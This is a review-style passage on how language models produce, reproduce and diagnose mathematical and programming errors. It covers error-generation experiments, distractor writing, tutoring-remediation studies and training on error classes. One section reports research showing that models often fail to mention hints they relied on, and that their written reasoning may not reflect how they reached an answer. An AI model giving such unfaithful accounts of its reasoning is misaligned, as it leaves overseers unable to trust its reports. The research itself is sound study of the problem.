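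A model trained on text written by people could repeat their errors without sharing the causes. For example, whole-number bias can lead a pupil to add the numerators and denominators separately and answer 2/5 to 1/2 + 1/3. If similar mistakes appear in a model's training data, the model may learn that 2/5 is a likely continuation of such a sum. It would then give the same answer without having anything like the pupil's misunderstanding of fractions.

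Training text could also affect which problems are hard for a model, even if every solution in it is correct. Opedal and colleagues examined three public collections of word problems that the models had probably seen in training. They found 15 comparison problems with helpful keywords and 3 with misleading ones, and about 260 transfer problems for every 18 comparison problems. A model trained on this mix would have seen more examples of the versions that children find easier. However, the keyword counts are very small, and the full training data is unknown.

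This explanation could also account for why carrying had no effect on the models. Children find carrying hard partly because they have to hold a digit in mind while working on the next column. Training on correctly solved sums doesn't give a model that limitation. Opedal and colleagues don't rule out that models and people understand word problems and plan solutions in similar ways, but they consider the influence of the training data more plausible.

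In physics, Wheeler and Scherr (cited by Tufino and colleagues) found that a chatbot's wrong answers often mirrored common student misconceptions. Their material had been public for years, and the resemblance largely disappeared on the unpublished test. This would be expected if models had picked up students' errors from discussions of well-known questions, but the newer test was also given to newer models and included many more difficult drawings.

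A better test would be to look for related errors, such as saying that 1/4 is larger than 1/3 or that 12/13 + 7/8 is about 19. If a model gives 2/5 for the original sum but gets these two questions right, it probably doesn't share the pupil's misconception. If it gets all three wrong, even with unfamiliar numbers and wording, it is more likely to share the misconception. This wouldn't be proof, because the model could have learned the whole group of errors from its training text.

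### Whether the written steps show how a model reached its answer

The profiles described so far are based on what models write. Tufino and colleagues stress that they classified the text, not the process behind it, so a "visual error" means only that the written description was wrong. Some of these errors did not affect the answer. Gemini 3 Flash misdescribed one diagram in 23 of 30 attempts but always chose the right option, because the mistake affected only one of the wrong options.

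Researchers call written reasoning "faithful" if it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two possible routes from the question to the answer. In faithful reasoning, information passes through the written steps. The model may instead take a shortcut that bypasses them, and the steps may then look convincing even though they didn't produce the answer.

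Researchers often test for shortcuts by putting a hint in the question and checking whether the model follows it without saying so. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which models trained to reason at length mentioned their reliance on a hint less than 20% of the time. If someone added "I think the answer is 3 hours" to the tank problem with the 6-hour drain, a model might adopt this answer and then write a solution that ignores the drain. A coder who saw only the solution would record structural misframing, even though the hint caused the error.

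A model's written steps matter more to its answer in some tasks than in others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. It also cites a 2026 study in which models often kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. Error labels are therefore probably more trustworthy for a long calculation than for a question the model can answer immediately.

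The type of model may matter too. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than non-reasoning models, but the comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of questions. The effect of size is less clear. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* and *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) disagree about what the same 2023 experiments found. The first reports that larger models reasoned less faithfully, and the second reports that they reasoned more faithfully.

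Most of these studies also test whether a whole solution is faithful, whereas an error label usually refers to a single step. A solution might depend on its written steps in general but not on the one a coder marked as the mistake.

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on a particular step by changing that step and letting the model continue. For example, they might take a solution that allows 1.5 hours for the second half of the tank and replace that figure with the correct 3 hours. If the model now answers 4.5 hours, its answer depends on that step. If it still answers 3, it may have reached the answer in some other way. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* describes similar tests, such as asking for the answer without reasoning or replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the written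 steps.

*Position* (2026) describes a test that changes whatever in the question the written reasoning treats as decisive, then checks whether the model responds as that reasoning implies. A solution that ignores the drain implies that the drain's speed makes no difference, so a model that reasoned this way should still answer 3 hours when the drain takes 12 hours instead of 6. If its answer changes, the drain probably influenced the model in a way the written solution left out.

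Without such tests, a label such as "ignores the drain" can describe a model's solution but not explain its answer. The same is true of students, who may write down a neat method after reaching the answer another way. But researchers can give a model the same problem many times from the same starting point, changing one thing at a time, which they can't do with a student who remembers the earlier attempts.

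## Producing errors of a requested kind

Trainee teachers learning to recognise structural misframing need correctly labelled examples of wrong solutions that contain it. Tutoring programs can use such solutions as exercises in which students find the mistake, and researchers can use them to compare how well teaching corrects different kinds of error. Writers of multiple-choice tests need wrong options, called distractors, that match the mistakes students make.

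Authentic examples of student errors are scarce. Collecting them means recruiting students, obtaining consent and paying experts to label the work, and sharing them means removing anything that identifies a student. Even a large collection may have few examples of each error. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) used 1,857 school mathematics questions from the tutoring platform Eedi. Experts had labelled 4,338 of the answer options with 2,587 different misconceptions, an average of fewer than two examples of each. The experts had also written the wrong options, so these are not samples of students' work.

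### A writer and a checker

Yang and Li tested whether language models could fill the gap by writing errors of a requested kind. One model, the generator, receives a problem and one of the five error classes and writes a wrong solution of that class. A second model, the checker, decides whether the solution is wrong and belongs to the class. If it fails either test, the generator writes another.

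One problem asks for the number that gives 27 when 15 is added to a quarter of it. When asked for a slip, a generator wrote a correct solution and answered 48, which is a failure. Another draft reached 12 for a quarter of the number, then multiplied by 3 instead of 4 and answered 36, which is a success. A draft also fails if it contains a different kind of error or if it admits to not knowing. The success rate is therefore

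success rate = (wrong solutions of the requested class that admit no ignorance) / (all cases)

Yang and Li took 20 questions from TheoremQA, a collection of university-level problems in mathematics, physics and related subjects. They requested all five classes for each question under nine conditions, with three sets of models, for a total of 20 × 5 × 9 × 3 = 2,700 cases. One of the two researchers judged the final solutions. The table shows the success rates for five of the conditions.

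| Condition | o3 writes, GPT-4o checks | GPT-5 does both | GPT-5-mini does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correct answer, no checker | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Correct answer supplied, no checker | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Correct answer and checker | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Correct answer, checker and feedback on the rejected draft | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| The same, with 25 example errors instead of 8 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

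The other four conditions added summaries of the subject or replaced the checker with a small trained classifier. Across all nine, success ranged from 0.50 to 0.71.

Supplying the correct answer raised success by 5 to 7 percentage points for two of the set-ups and made almost no difference for GPT-5. Feedback, which consisted of the generator's last rejected draft and the checker's reason for rejecting it, raised the o3 set-up's success by 21 points but slightly lowered success for the other two. Most such differences are uncertain because there were only 20 questions. When Yang and Li recalculated the results for every way of redrawing the 20 questions with replacement, only two of 18 comparisons between conditions showed a clear difference: the o3 set-up's gain from feedback and its loss from the longer list of examples.

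The checkers also judged drafts poorly when Yang and Li tested each one separately on 100 drafts that the researcher had already labelled. GPT-4o accepted only 38 drafts and rejected 37 of the 62 good ones, which probably explains why adding it without feedback did more harm than good. GPT-5 accepted 92, including about 32 of the 38 bad ones. Replacing the eight drafts it rejected with good ones would have raised the number of successes to 68 at most. The 70 in the table came from a separate run, so part of GPT-5's gain from the checker may be due to chance.

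### The two hard classes

Success depended much more on the requested error class than on the condition. The next table gives the success rates with the correct answer, the checker and feedback.

| Requested class | o3 and GPT-4o | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Knowledge gap | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Misconception | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Wrong procedure choice | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
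| Structural blindness | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The low scores for knowledge gaps come mostly from the scoring rule. When asked whether the points with non-negative coordinates form a subspace of the plane, one generator wrote that it wasn't sure which properties to check and reached no conclusion. An automated search of every solution found such phrases in 424 of the 540 knowledge-gap cases and in no other class. The researcher had judged 376 of those 424 to be wrong and of the right class. Counting them as successes would raise GPT-5's average over seven of the conditions from 0.65 to 0.83.

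Excluding them makes sense for an exercise in finding mistakes, since "I'm not sure" contains no mistake to find. But the program also excluded solutions that expressed doubt and then committed to a wrong answer, as a real student might, so the result doesn't show that models can't portray a knowledge gap convincingly.

Structural blindness was also hard to produce, although none of its drafts admitted ignorance. In an early check, GPT-5 wrote one draft for each of the 100 combinations of question and class. Manual inspection found that 18 drafts missed the requested class, including 10 of the 20 meant to show structural blindness. When GPT-5 judged the drafts, it found only 8 misses, 4 of them for structural blindness, so a model may accept many structural errors that a person would reject. In the main experiment, the o3 set-up with feedback needed an average of 6.1 attempts before GPT-4o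 accepted a structural error, compared with 2.5 for a slip.

Some of the questions may not suit the requested class of error. One asks for the solution of 2x³ + eˣ = 10 by the Newton–Raphson method, which repeatedly improves an estimate. A slip is easy to write for this question, but the question has few separate parts whose interaction a solver could overlook.

The class is also hard to illustrate. In one of Yang and Li's examples, 30 students in a group like maths, 20 like science and 10 like both, and the question is how many like only one subject. The wrong solution calculates 30 + 20 − 10 = 40, while the correct answer is 20 + 10 = 30. Yang and Li call this structural blindness because the solver subtracted the overlap once instead of twice. But 40 is the number of students who like at least one subject, so the solver may have understood the overlap and used the method for that more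 familiar question.

### How far the labels can be trusted

The researcher who labelled the 2,700 solutions knew which error class the generator had been asked for. A labeller who expects structural blindness in the example above will probably see it, but might choose another label without that expectation. No second person labelled the solutions, so no kappa could be calculated to estimate how often this mattered. Yang and Li call the results provisional and plan a blinded study of 240 cases.

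The researcher also recorded only whether each solution contained the requested kind of error, so a failed case could be either a correct solution or an error of another class. The difference matters because a generator that solves the problem correctly has to be made to stick to a mistake, while one that chooses a wrong procedure when asked for a structural error needs a clearer definition of structural errors.

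A larger run with GPT-5 on 180 further questions is inconclusive. With feedback, the checker accepted 55% of first drafts and 89% within five attempts, but nobody verified that these acceptances were correct. The trained classifier has a more basic fault, since its training text accidentally included the labels it was meant to predict.

### Checking an error by reproducing it

Ross and Andreas's method, MISTAKE, avoids human labels during training by checking whether an inferred misconception leads back to the wrong answer it is meant to explain. A model first proposes three wrong answers to a question. For each answer, it infers a misconception that might have produced the error, then solves the question as a student with that misconception would. If this gives the original wrong answer, the example passes the check.

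Suppose the task is to find the range of 2, 2, 4, 17 and −10, which is 17 − (−10) = 27. For the wrong answer 17, the model might infer that the student takes the range to be the largest number. A simulated student with this belief answers 17, so the example passes. For the wrong answer 2, the model might infer only that the student doesn't subtract the smallest number from the largest. That is too vague to predict a specific answer, so a simulated student might subtract the last number from the first and get 12 instead of 2.

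Ross and Andreas train two models, one to simulate students and one to infer misconceptions, giving more weight to examples that pass. The trained models then produce new examples, and the cycle repeats. The table shows the effect on Llama 3.1 8B, measured against the experts' labels and wrong options for questions not used in training.

| Task | Before | After | GPT-4.1, without training |
|---|---|---|---|
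| Pick the wrong answer that a given misconception leads to | 40.8% | 44.4% | 66.3% |
| Infer the misconception from a wrong answer (1 is perfect) | 0.178 | 0.204 | 0.271 |
| Share of generated distractors that match an expert's | 22.6% | 37.1% | 44.7% |

The gains are small in the first two tasks and larger in the third. Even without training, discarding distractors that failed the check raised GPT-4.1's share of matches from 44.7% to 49.0%. GPT-4.1 solved 92.4% of the questions correctly, so following a misconception was much harder for it than doing the mathematics.

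A misconception that passes the check isn't necessarily the one behind a student's error, because several may lead to the same answer, like the two wrong routes to 3 hours in the tank problem. The check also needs an error specific enough to work out an answer from, such as "ignores the drain." "Structural blindness" is too vague for that, so Yang and Li's generator would have to specify exactly which relation the solver overlooks before anyone could apply the check.

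### Writing distractors

A good distractor gives the answer that a particular error would produce. When simplifying (6 + 9m)/3, for example, a student who divides only the 6 gets 2 + 9m instead of 2 + 3m, and one who first adds 6 and 9m to make 15m gets 5m. In *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?*, Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues (2026) examined how DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 write distractors for 429 of the Eedi questions. In more than 90% of the reasoning they analysed, the models worked out a full correct solution before proposing any distractors. The models then usually changed one step in that solution, much as test writers are advised to do.

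The resulting distractors matched the experts' 52% of the time, and 56% when DeepSeek was given the correct answer. Two of Yang and Li's set-ups also made modest gains with the same help. Having the correct answer helps because a model that has the wrong solution can't reliably depart from the right one.

Matching the experts is an incomplete standard, however. When Zengaffinen and colleagues asked DeepSeek to make a described error, 92% of its answers were consistent with the description, but only 62% matched a distractor the experts had written for that error. Many of the remaining answers were reasonable results of the same mistake. DeepSeek was weaker at choosing among candidate distractors than at producing them, and in low-scoring cases models discarded about one plausible distractor per problem.

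*Improving Automated Distractor Generation for Math Multiple-choice Questions with Overgenerate-and-rank* (2024) has a model write ten distractors and keeps the three that a second model predicts students will choose most often. *LookAlike* (2025) instead trains a model to write distractors that match their stated errors, using the model's own inconsistent outputs as examples of what to avoid.

### What would show that an error is realistic

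Yang and Li didn't compare their generated errors with real students' work, so their success rate doesn't measure realism. One possible test of realism is whether experts can tell generated errors from real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed two annotators a mix of faulty programs by students and Claude Sonnet 4. The annotators judged 84% of Claude's programs to be students' work and rated its errors as more plausible than the students' errors, at 4.27 out of 5 against 3.78.

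The 84% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the annotators recognised real students' programs as such, because someone who attributed almost everything to students would produce a similar figure. The mix of errors also differed considerably:

| Type of error | Students | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty condition | 24.9% | 46.4% |
| Boundary, such as stopping one step too early | 12.2% | 21.9% |
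| Misunderstood requirement or algorithm | 14.6% | 16.8% |
| Other, including unsuitable strategies and several faults at once | 28.3% | 7.1% |

Claude's instructions called for exactly one error per program, which partly explains the difference. Keramati and colleagues call the result an "idealized novice". Its errors are easy to recognise, so they may suit a first lesson in diagnosis. But a teacher trained only on them would see few of the unsuitable strategies and combined faults that made up over a quarter of the students' errors.

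Comparing proportions can mislead too. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) asked models to take a reading test as Norwegian ten-year-olds. The real pupils averaged 69%, while the leading models scored almost perfectly. A weak model came closest to the pupils' spread of scores, but it was effectively guessing, which isn't how the pupils got questions wrong.

The obvious test of a distractor is whether students choose it. A common guideline, cited in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026), is that each should attract at least about 5% of test-takers, except in very easy questions. Expert opinion is no substitute for data on students' choices. In *Brains vs. Algorithms?* (2026), Liu, Li and colleagues had four experts and 80 students consider distractors written by people and by ChatGPT. In a question about what a variable in a formula stood for, the experts'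 favourite distractor was one of ChatGPT's, but no student chose it at the first attempt.

A popular distractor doesn't necessarily reveal a misconception. In another question from the same study, students were asked to tick the phrases a program could find in a review, and 60% ticked "top notch". It was wrong only because the review spelled it with a hyphen, so many of those students may just have read carelessly. A diagnostic distractor should also attract weaker students more than stronger ones, and models are poor at predicting this. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026), simulated students' choices of distractor had a correlation of 0.32 with real students' choices, but the correlation was only 0.09 for which distractors separate weak students from strong ones.

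A stricter test is whether a model can reproduce the error that a particular student made. Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, gave models the earlier turns of real tutoring conversations and compared each model's next reply with the student's. Where the student had made an error, models that were only prompted to act as students made the same one in about 1% to 3% of cases. The best trained model did so in 8%. A 100% match is not a realistic target, since two real students might make different errors at the same point, but a tutor tested on these simulated students would rarely encounter the errors that the real ones made.

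The steps in a generated solution need checking as well as the answer. Ikram and colleagues use a problem in which Julia buys a package of spoons, receives 5 more, uses 3 and has 12 left. The package held 10, but the student answered 4. Claude Sonnet 4, asked to explain the 4, solved the problem correctly and then subtracted 6 from 10 for no good reason. A more believable mistake would be to compute 12 − 5 − 3 = 4. Ikram and colleagues reject solutions like Claude's, but they use a language model to judge them, and a language model also wrote the "student" errors in their source collection.

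Solutions that pass could still reflect how a model represents student errors, which may differ from the errors students make. To test this for structural misframing, researchers could interview students who ignored the drain, keep the written solutions of those who had misunderstood its effect, and mix them with generated ones. Coders would then label all the solutions without knowing their source or the requested class. If they found misframing as often in the generated solutions as in the students', the generated ones would at least be usable examples of the class. Researchers would still have to count errors in real student work to learn whether misframing is common enough to be worth teaching about.

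## Acting on a diagnosis in teaching and in training models

An accurate diagnosis helps a pupil only if it leads to a better remedy than the teacher would otherwise have chosen. A teacher who knows only that an answer is wrong can still explain the correct method again. Education researchers have therefore compared help aimed at a pupil's particular error with help that ignores it. More recently, researchers have used error classes to write instructions and training material for language models.

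### Explaining the error or reteaching the method

In 1989, Derek Sleeman, who introduced the term "mal-rule", and his colleagues published a series of studies comparing two ways for human tutors to help high-school students with algebra. *Diagnosis can Help in Intelligent Tutoring* (Nicolson, 1992) describes the design. In "model-based remediation", the tutor identified the type of error and explained why it was wrong. In reteaching, the tutor ignored the type of error and explained the correct procedure. A control group received no help.

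Suppose a student turns 2x + 3 = 11 into 2x = 14. A tutor using model-based remediation would point out that the student moved the 3 without changing its sign. A tutor using reteaching would only show how to subtract 3 from both sides.

Sleeman and colleagues found that reteaching and model-based remediation, which targets a student's diagnosed errors, both worked better than no help, and that neither worked better than the other. They concluded that reteaching "appears to be as effective" when the lessons and the help consist mainly of rules and procedures. They inferred that ordinary teaching software would do as well as programs that diagnose errors.

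One possible reason is that a clear demonstration of the correct procedure fixes many mal-rules at once. Another is that students' errors change, so a student who has already switched to a different mal-rule gains little from an explanation of the old one.

The result may not extend to wrong procedure choice, because reteaching may only demonstrate a method that the student can already carry out.

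### Messages about particular wrong answers

Nicolson tested the same question with SUMIT, an arithmetic program that could recognise up to 20 bugs in each of the four operations. A class of nine-year-olds took a subtraction test, and Nicolson used the scores to form two matched groups of about 11 children each. Each child then had two half-hour sessions with the program. One group used the normal version, and the other used a version with the diagnosis turned off.

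On a second written test, the diagnostic group's average score had risen by 0.75 standard deviations and the other group's by 0.30. This difference wasn't statistically significant. However, in an analysis that left out children who had scored 29 or 30 out of 30 at the start, the diagnostic group got rid of significantly more bugs. A few weak pupils accounted for most of the effect, including one who went from 5 correct answers to 30.

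Nicolson suggests several reasons why these results differ from Sleeman's. SUMIT's messages were short, whereas the algebra tutors' explanations were long and may have left less time for reteaching. SUMIT's list of bugs came from mistakes children had made with an earlier version. Stronger pupils may also need only a signal that something is wrong, because many of their errors are slips. A weaker pupil who gets only that signal may invent a faulty repair.

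The two versions also differed in when they gave help, although Nicolson argues that diagnosis was the only difference. When a child forgot a carried digit in an addition, for example, the diagnostic version displayed "Remember to add in the 1 you've carried from the units". The other version displayed "Bad luck, please try again" and explained the correct step only if the child asked or had made three errors. The diagnostic group therefore got useful instructions sooner. A third version that showed the correct step after every error, whatever its cause, would have separated the effect of diagnosis from that of earlier help.

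In *When More Intelligent Tutoring in the Form of Buggy Messages*, Selent and Heffernan (2015) ran two larger randomised trials in ASSISTments, an online tutoring system. The students practised one-step equations, which American schools usually teach at age 12 or 13. When a student entered a wrong answer that the researchers had predicted, the system showed a message about the likely mistake. The analysis excluded students who finished without needing help, since they never saw the messages.

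| | Text messages | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Students with and without error messages | 118 and 104 | 321 and 328 |
| Other help for the group with messages | Worked example and step-by-step hints | None |
| Help for the group without messages | Worked example and step-by-step hints | A hint that gave the answer |
| Finished the exercise, with and without messages | 68% and 64% | 86% and 88% |
| Average problems needed to finish, with and without messages | 5.8 and 6.0 | 6.9 and 7.3 |

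None of these differences was statistically significant, and the messages had no clear effect on the problem after a student's first mistake. The text trial is the better test of diagnosis because both groups had the same good hints and only one also had the messages. But it was too small to rule out a useful benefit. A rough calculation from its completion rates gives a range from 9 percentage points worse with the messages to 16 points better. For the videos, the range is 8 points worse to 3 points better, but that trial compared a video with being told the answer, so it tested more than diagnosis.

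The messages could also have given the wrong cause for an error. A student who answers 7 to x + 2 = 5 has probably added 2 instead of subtracting it, but may instead have misread the equation as x − 2 = 5.

### What to tell a pupil who has gone wrong

A tutor can use a diagnosis without describing the error. *Effective Feedback Content for Tutoring Complex Skills* reports an experiment with a program that teaches geometry proofs. Students did better when the feedback was about the goals of the proof than when it gave the reasons for their error or only indicated that they had made one. For the solver who ignores the drain in the tank problem, feedback on goals might be "Find out how fast the water rises once the drain is open", and feedback on reasons might be "You forgot that the drain removes water." Both require the tutor to know where the solution went wrong, but the first also gives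 the solver something to do next.

A diagnosis can also identify only the topic a student hasn't mastered. *SMART* (Shute, 1995) describes a statistics tutor that divides its course into small units, estimates how well the student knows each one and reteaches those below a set standard. The tutor doesn't try to list every faulty procedure. A student who can't calculate a variance gets more teaching on variance, whether the cause is a forgotten formula or a false belief.

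Shute calls the evidence on tailored help "equivocal". She cites two publications that found no advantage in remedying specific errors, one of them by Sleeman and colleagues, and five that found an advantage for more personalised help. She wrote or co-wrote three of those five. Personalised help can also be tailored to things other than the kind of error, so a program could succeed by choosing the right topic or level of difficulty even if diagnosing the error added nothing.

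### Teachers' knowledge of common misconceptions

Philip Sadler and colleagues found in 2013 that students tended to learn more when their science teachers knew which misconceptions were likely. This seems to favour diagnosis, but a teacher can know which misconceptions are common without knowing which ones a particular student holds. A teacher who expects a class to overlook the drain in a tank problem can begin the lesson by comparing tanks with and without an open drain. This may help the whole class without the teacher diagnosing anyone.

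The result is also a correlation. Teachers who know the common misconceptions may be more experienced or may explain things better in general. To measure what individual diagnosis adds, researchers could give every teacher a list of common misconceptions, and also give a randomly chosen half of the teachers a diagnosis of each of their students. If those teachers' students learned more, knowledge of common misconceptions couldn't explain the difference.

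### A checklist based on a model's errors

Researchers can test remedies on language models more easily, because they can give the same model the same problems with and without the remedy. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models*, Yoshida, Nishida and Nishida (2026) started with 583 wrong answers that Llama 3.3 70B gave to problems from the MATH collection. They sorted the errors by hand into 21 classes in five groups, giving some answers more than one label.

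| Group | Labels | Most common classes |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and reasoning | 230 | Inappropriate theorem (77), invalid inference (57), wrong choice among possible final answers (38) |
| Understanding the problem | 185 | Misread figure, table or graph (69), ignored condition (53), added condition (31) |
| Arithmetic and algebraic manipulation | 135 | Numerical calculation (61), algebraic manipulation (39), miscounting (31) |
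| Mathematical concepts | 32 | Misremembered theorem or formula (19), confused concepts (13) |
| Other | 52 | Wrong value copied into the final answer (37), faulty answer key or correct answer (15) |

Yoshida and colleagues report that arithmetic and algebraic manipulation made up 23.2% of errors. This is 135 divided by the 583 answers, but as a share of all 634 labels it is 21.3%. Conceptual errors made up only 5% of the labels, partly because of how the classes were defined. Using a theorem without meeting its conditions counts as a reasoning error, although the model may not have known them.

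Yoshida and colleagues used a fixed set of instructions rather than retraining. They wrote five questions for a model to consider at each step, aimed at eight of the classes. For example, the model had to check whether it had found all the conditions in the problem and whether the theorems it used applied. In one problem, the solver must find the smallest number of eggs, at least 200, that leaves one over when packed in twelves or in thirteens. Without the questions, the model answered 157, which is one more than 12 × 13 but below the minimum of 200. When given the questions, it added another 156 and correctly answered 313.

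The researchers compared the five questions with three simpler prompts. One contained only a request for step-by-step reasoning, another added a request to pay attention, and a third added two general questions about logic and understanding. The table shows the number of wrong answers to 4,300 problems, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | Step by step | Pay attention | Two general questions | Five specific questions |
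|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,110.9 | 1,104.8 | 1,102.0 | 1,078.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 691.7 | 596.2 | 473.8 | 442.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2,058.1 | 2,067.7 | 2,067.0 | 2,021.6 |

Every model did best with the specific questions, and the differences were statistically significant. But the advantage over the two general questions was only 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points. Compared with the basic prompt, Qwen made 249 fewer errors with the specific questions and 218 fewer with the general questions alone.

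Even the small advantage may not come from the error analysis. The specific prompt was longer and asked for more checks, so five equally detailed questions about rarer errors might have worked as well. Yoshida and colleagues also didn't classify the remaining errors, so it isn't known whether the eight targeted classes became less common.

The scoring adds some doubt, because a prompt that changed how a model wrote its answers could improve its score without improving its mathematics. When selecting errors to classify, the researchers removed correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 1 − √2 for −√2 + 1, but in the experiment they counted any answer that didn't match the key exactly as wrong. This may help to explain why Llama's error rate was 26% in the experiment, when the 583 classified answers were only 12% of the original 5,000.

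### Training on chosen kinds of error

Error classes can also determine what goes into a model's training data. In *LEMMA*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on solutions that go wrong and then recover. They first had GPT-4o classify the errors four models made on MATH. The most common classes were misinterpreting the question, using a formula where it doesn't apply and miscalculating. Misinterpretation accounted for 48.6% of one model's errors.

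They then built training examples in four steps:

1. Llama 3 8B solves problems and makes some errors of its own. GPT-4o writes further faulty solutions, each with a type of error drawn at random according to how often models make that type.
2. GPT-4o marks the first wrong step, and everything after it is removed.
3. GPT-4o adds a remark about the mistake and a correct solution. In one version it fixes the faulty step and continues, and in another it starts again with a fresh approach.
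4. The researchers keep only examples that end with the correct answer.

For the tank problem, an example might give 1.5 hours for the first half and another 1.5 for the second. The next lines would correct the second time to 3 hours, because the drain is open during that half, and give a total of 4.5 hours. Cutting the faulty solution after its first error gives the model practice in catching a mistake early instead of continuing from it.

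Pan and colleagues produced about 89,000 examples. Models trained on them did better than models trained in other ways, with average accuracy up to 13.3% higher for Llama 3 8B, and consistently made fewer of the main types of error. Training on the ordinary correct solutions raised overall accuracy but made some types of error more common, which an accuracy score alone would not have shown.

*Self-Error-Instruct* (2025) uses error classes to create new problems. The method summarises a model's mistakes in short phrases and groups them by similarity, then uses a second model to write more training examples for each group. A model that often misapplied a formula would be trained on more problems where that mistake is likely.

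### Training without error classes

*AMIR-GRPO* used its error taxonomy only after training, to describe the mistakes that remained. The method extends GRPO, a common way of training models to reason, in which a model writes several solutions to a problem and each receives a score. GRPO makes a solution more or less likely according to

A = (r − m) / s

where r is the solution's score, m is the group's average and s is its standard deviation. Suppose one of eight solutions is right and scores 1, while the other seven score 0. The right solution then gets 2.65 and each wrong one gets only −0.38. AMIR-GRPO adds a direct comparison between the right solution and each of the seven wrong ones, which pushes the model more strongly away from the errors.

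The researchers trained models on grade-school problems and tested them on harder ones. For Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy on one set of American competition problems rose from 45.0% with GRPO to 47.8% with AMIR-GRPO, and on a harder set from 4.2% to 5.8%. Accuracy on grade-school problems barely changed. The training scores depended on the final answer, its format and how accurate the model's confidence estimates were. Because they did not depend on the kind of error, the gains are not evidence that diagnosis helps.

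Afterwards, GPT-5 labelled the first wrong step in each faulty solution, and people checked the labels. The model trained with AMIR-GRPO went wrong less often near the beginning and end of its solutions. *AMIR-GRPO* takes this as a sign of fewer mistakes in setting up problems and in writing final answers. But the position of an error doesn't reliably show its type, because a setup mistake may not become visible until later, as when a solver ignores the drain.

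### Comparing sorted and unsorted errors

To test whether the error classes in a method such as LEMMA add anything, researchers need to compare it with equal training on unsorted errors. Both training sets should have the same problems, number of faulty solutions and kind of corrections, but researchers would choose the errors by class in one set and at random in the other. If both sets worked equally well, the benefit would come from practice in correcting mistakes rather than from the classes.

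The self-correction methods that Pan and colleagues compare with LEMMA don't isolate this difference. RefAug-90k uses almost as many examples as LEMMA and also relies on GPT-4o, but its examples add an alternative solution and a similar problem to a correct solution instead of correcting an error. LEMMA could therefore do better just because its examples include errors. Two other methods train on errors without choosing them by type, but they also differ from LEMMA in how they produce and correct the errors.

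Sorting errors by type may matter less in LEMMA than its design suggests. LEMMA draws error types in roughly the proportions in which models make them, so a large random sample of a model's own mistakes would have a similar mix. The types would be more useful for the errors that GPT-4o writes, since a model asked for any mistake might mostly produce arithmetic slips. But they would help only if GPT-4o wrote the type of error requested, and Yang and Li found that models often failed to do this for structural errors.

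Yoshida and colleagues make this kind of comparison for prompts, using general questions that ignore the 21 classes, but not for training. *AMIR-GRPO* has no sorted training data to compare. Sleeman's studies come closest to the comparison that is missing from the training research, because the retaught students also had a tutor's help, and the main difference between the groups was whether the tutor used the diagnosis.
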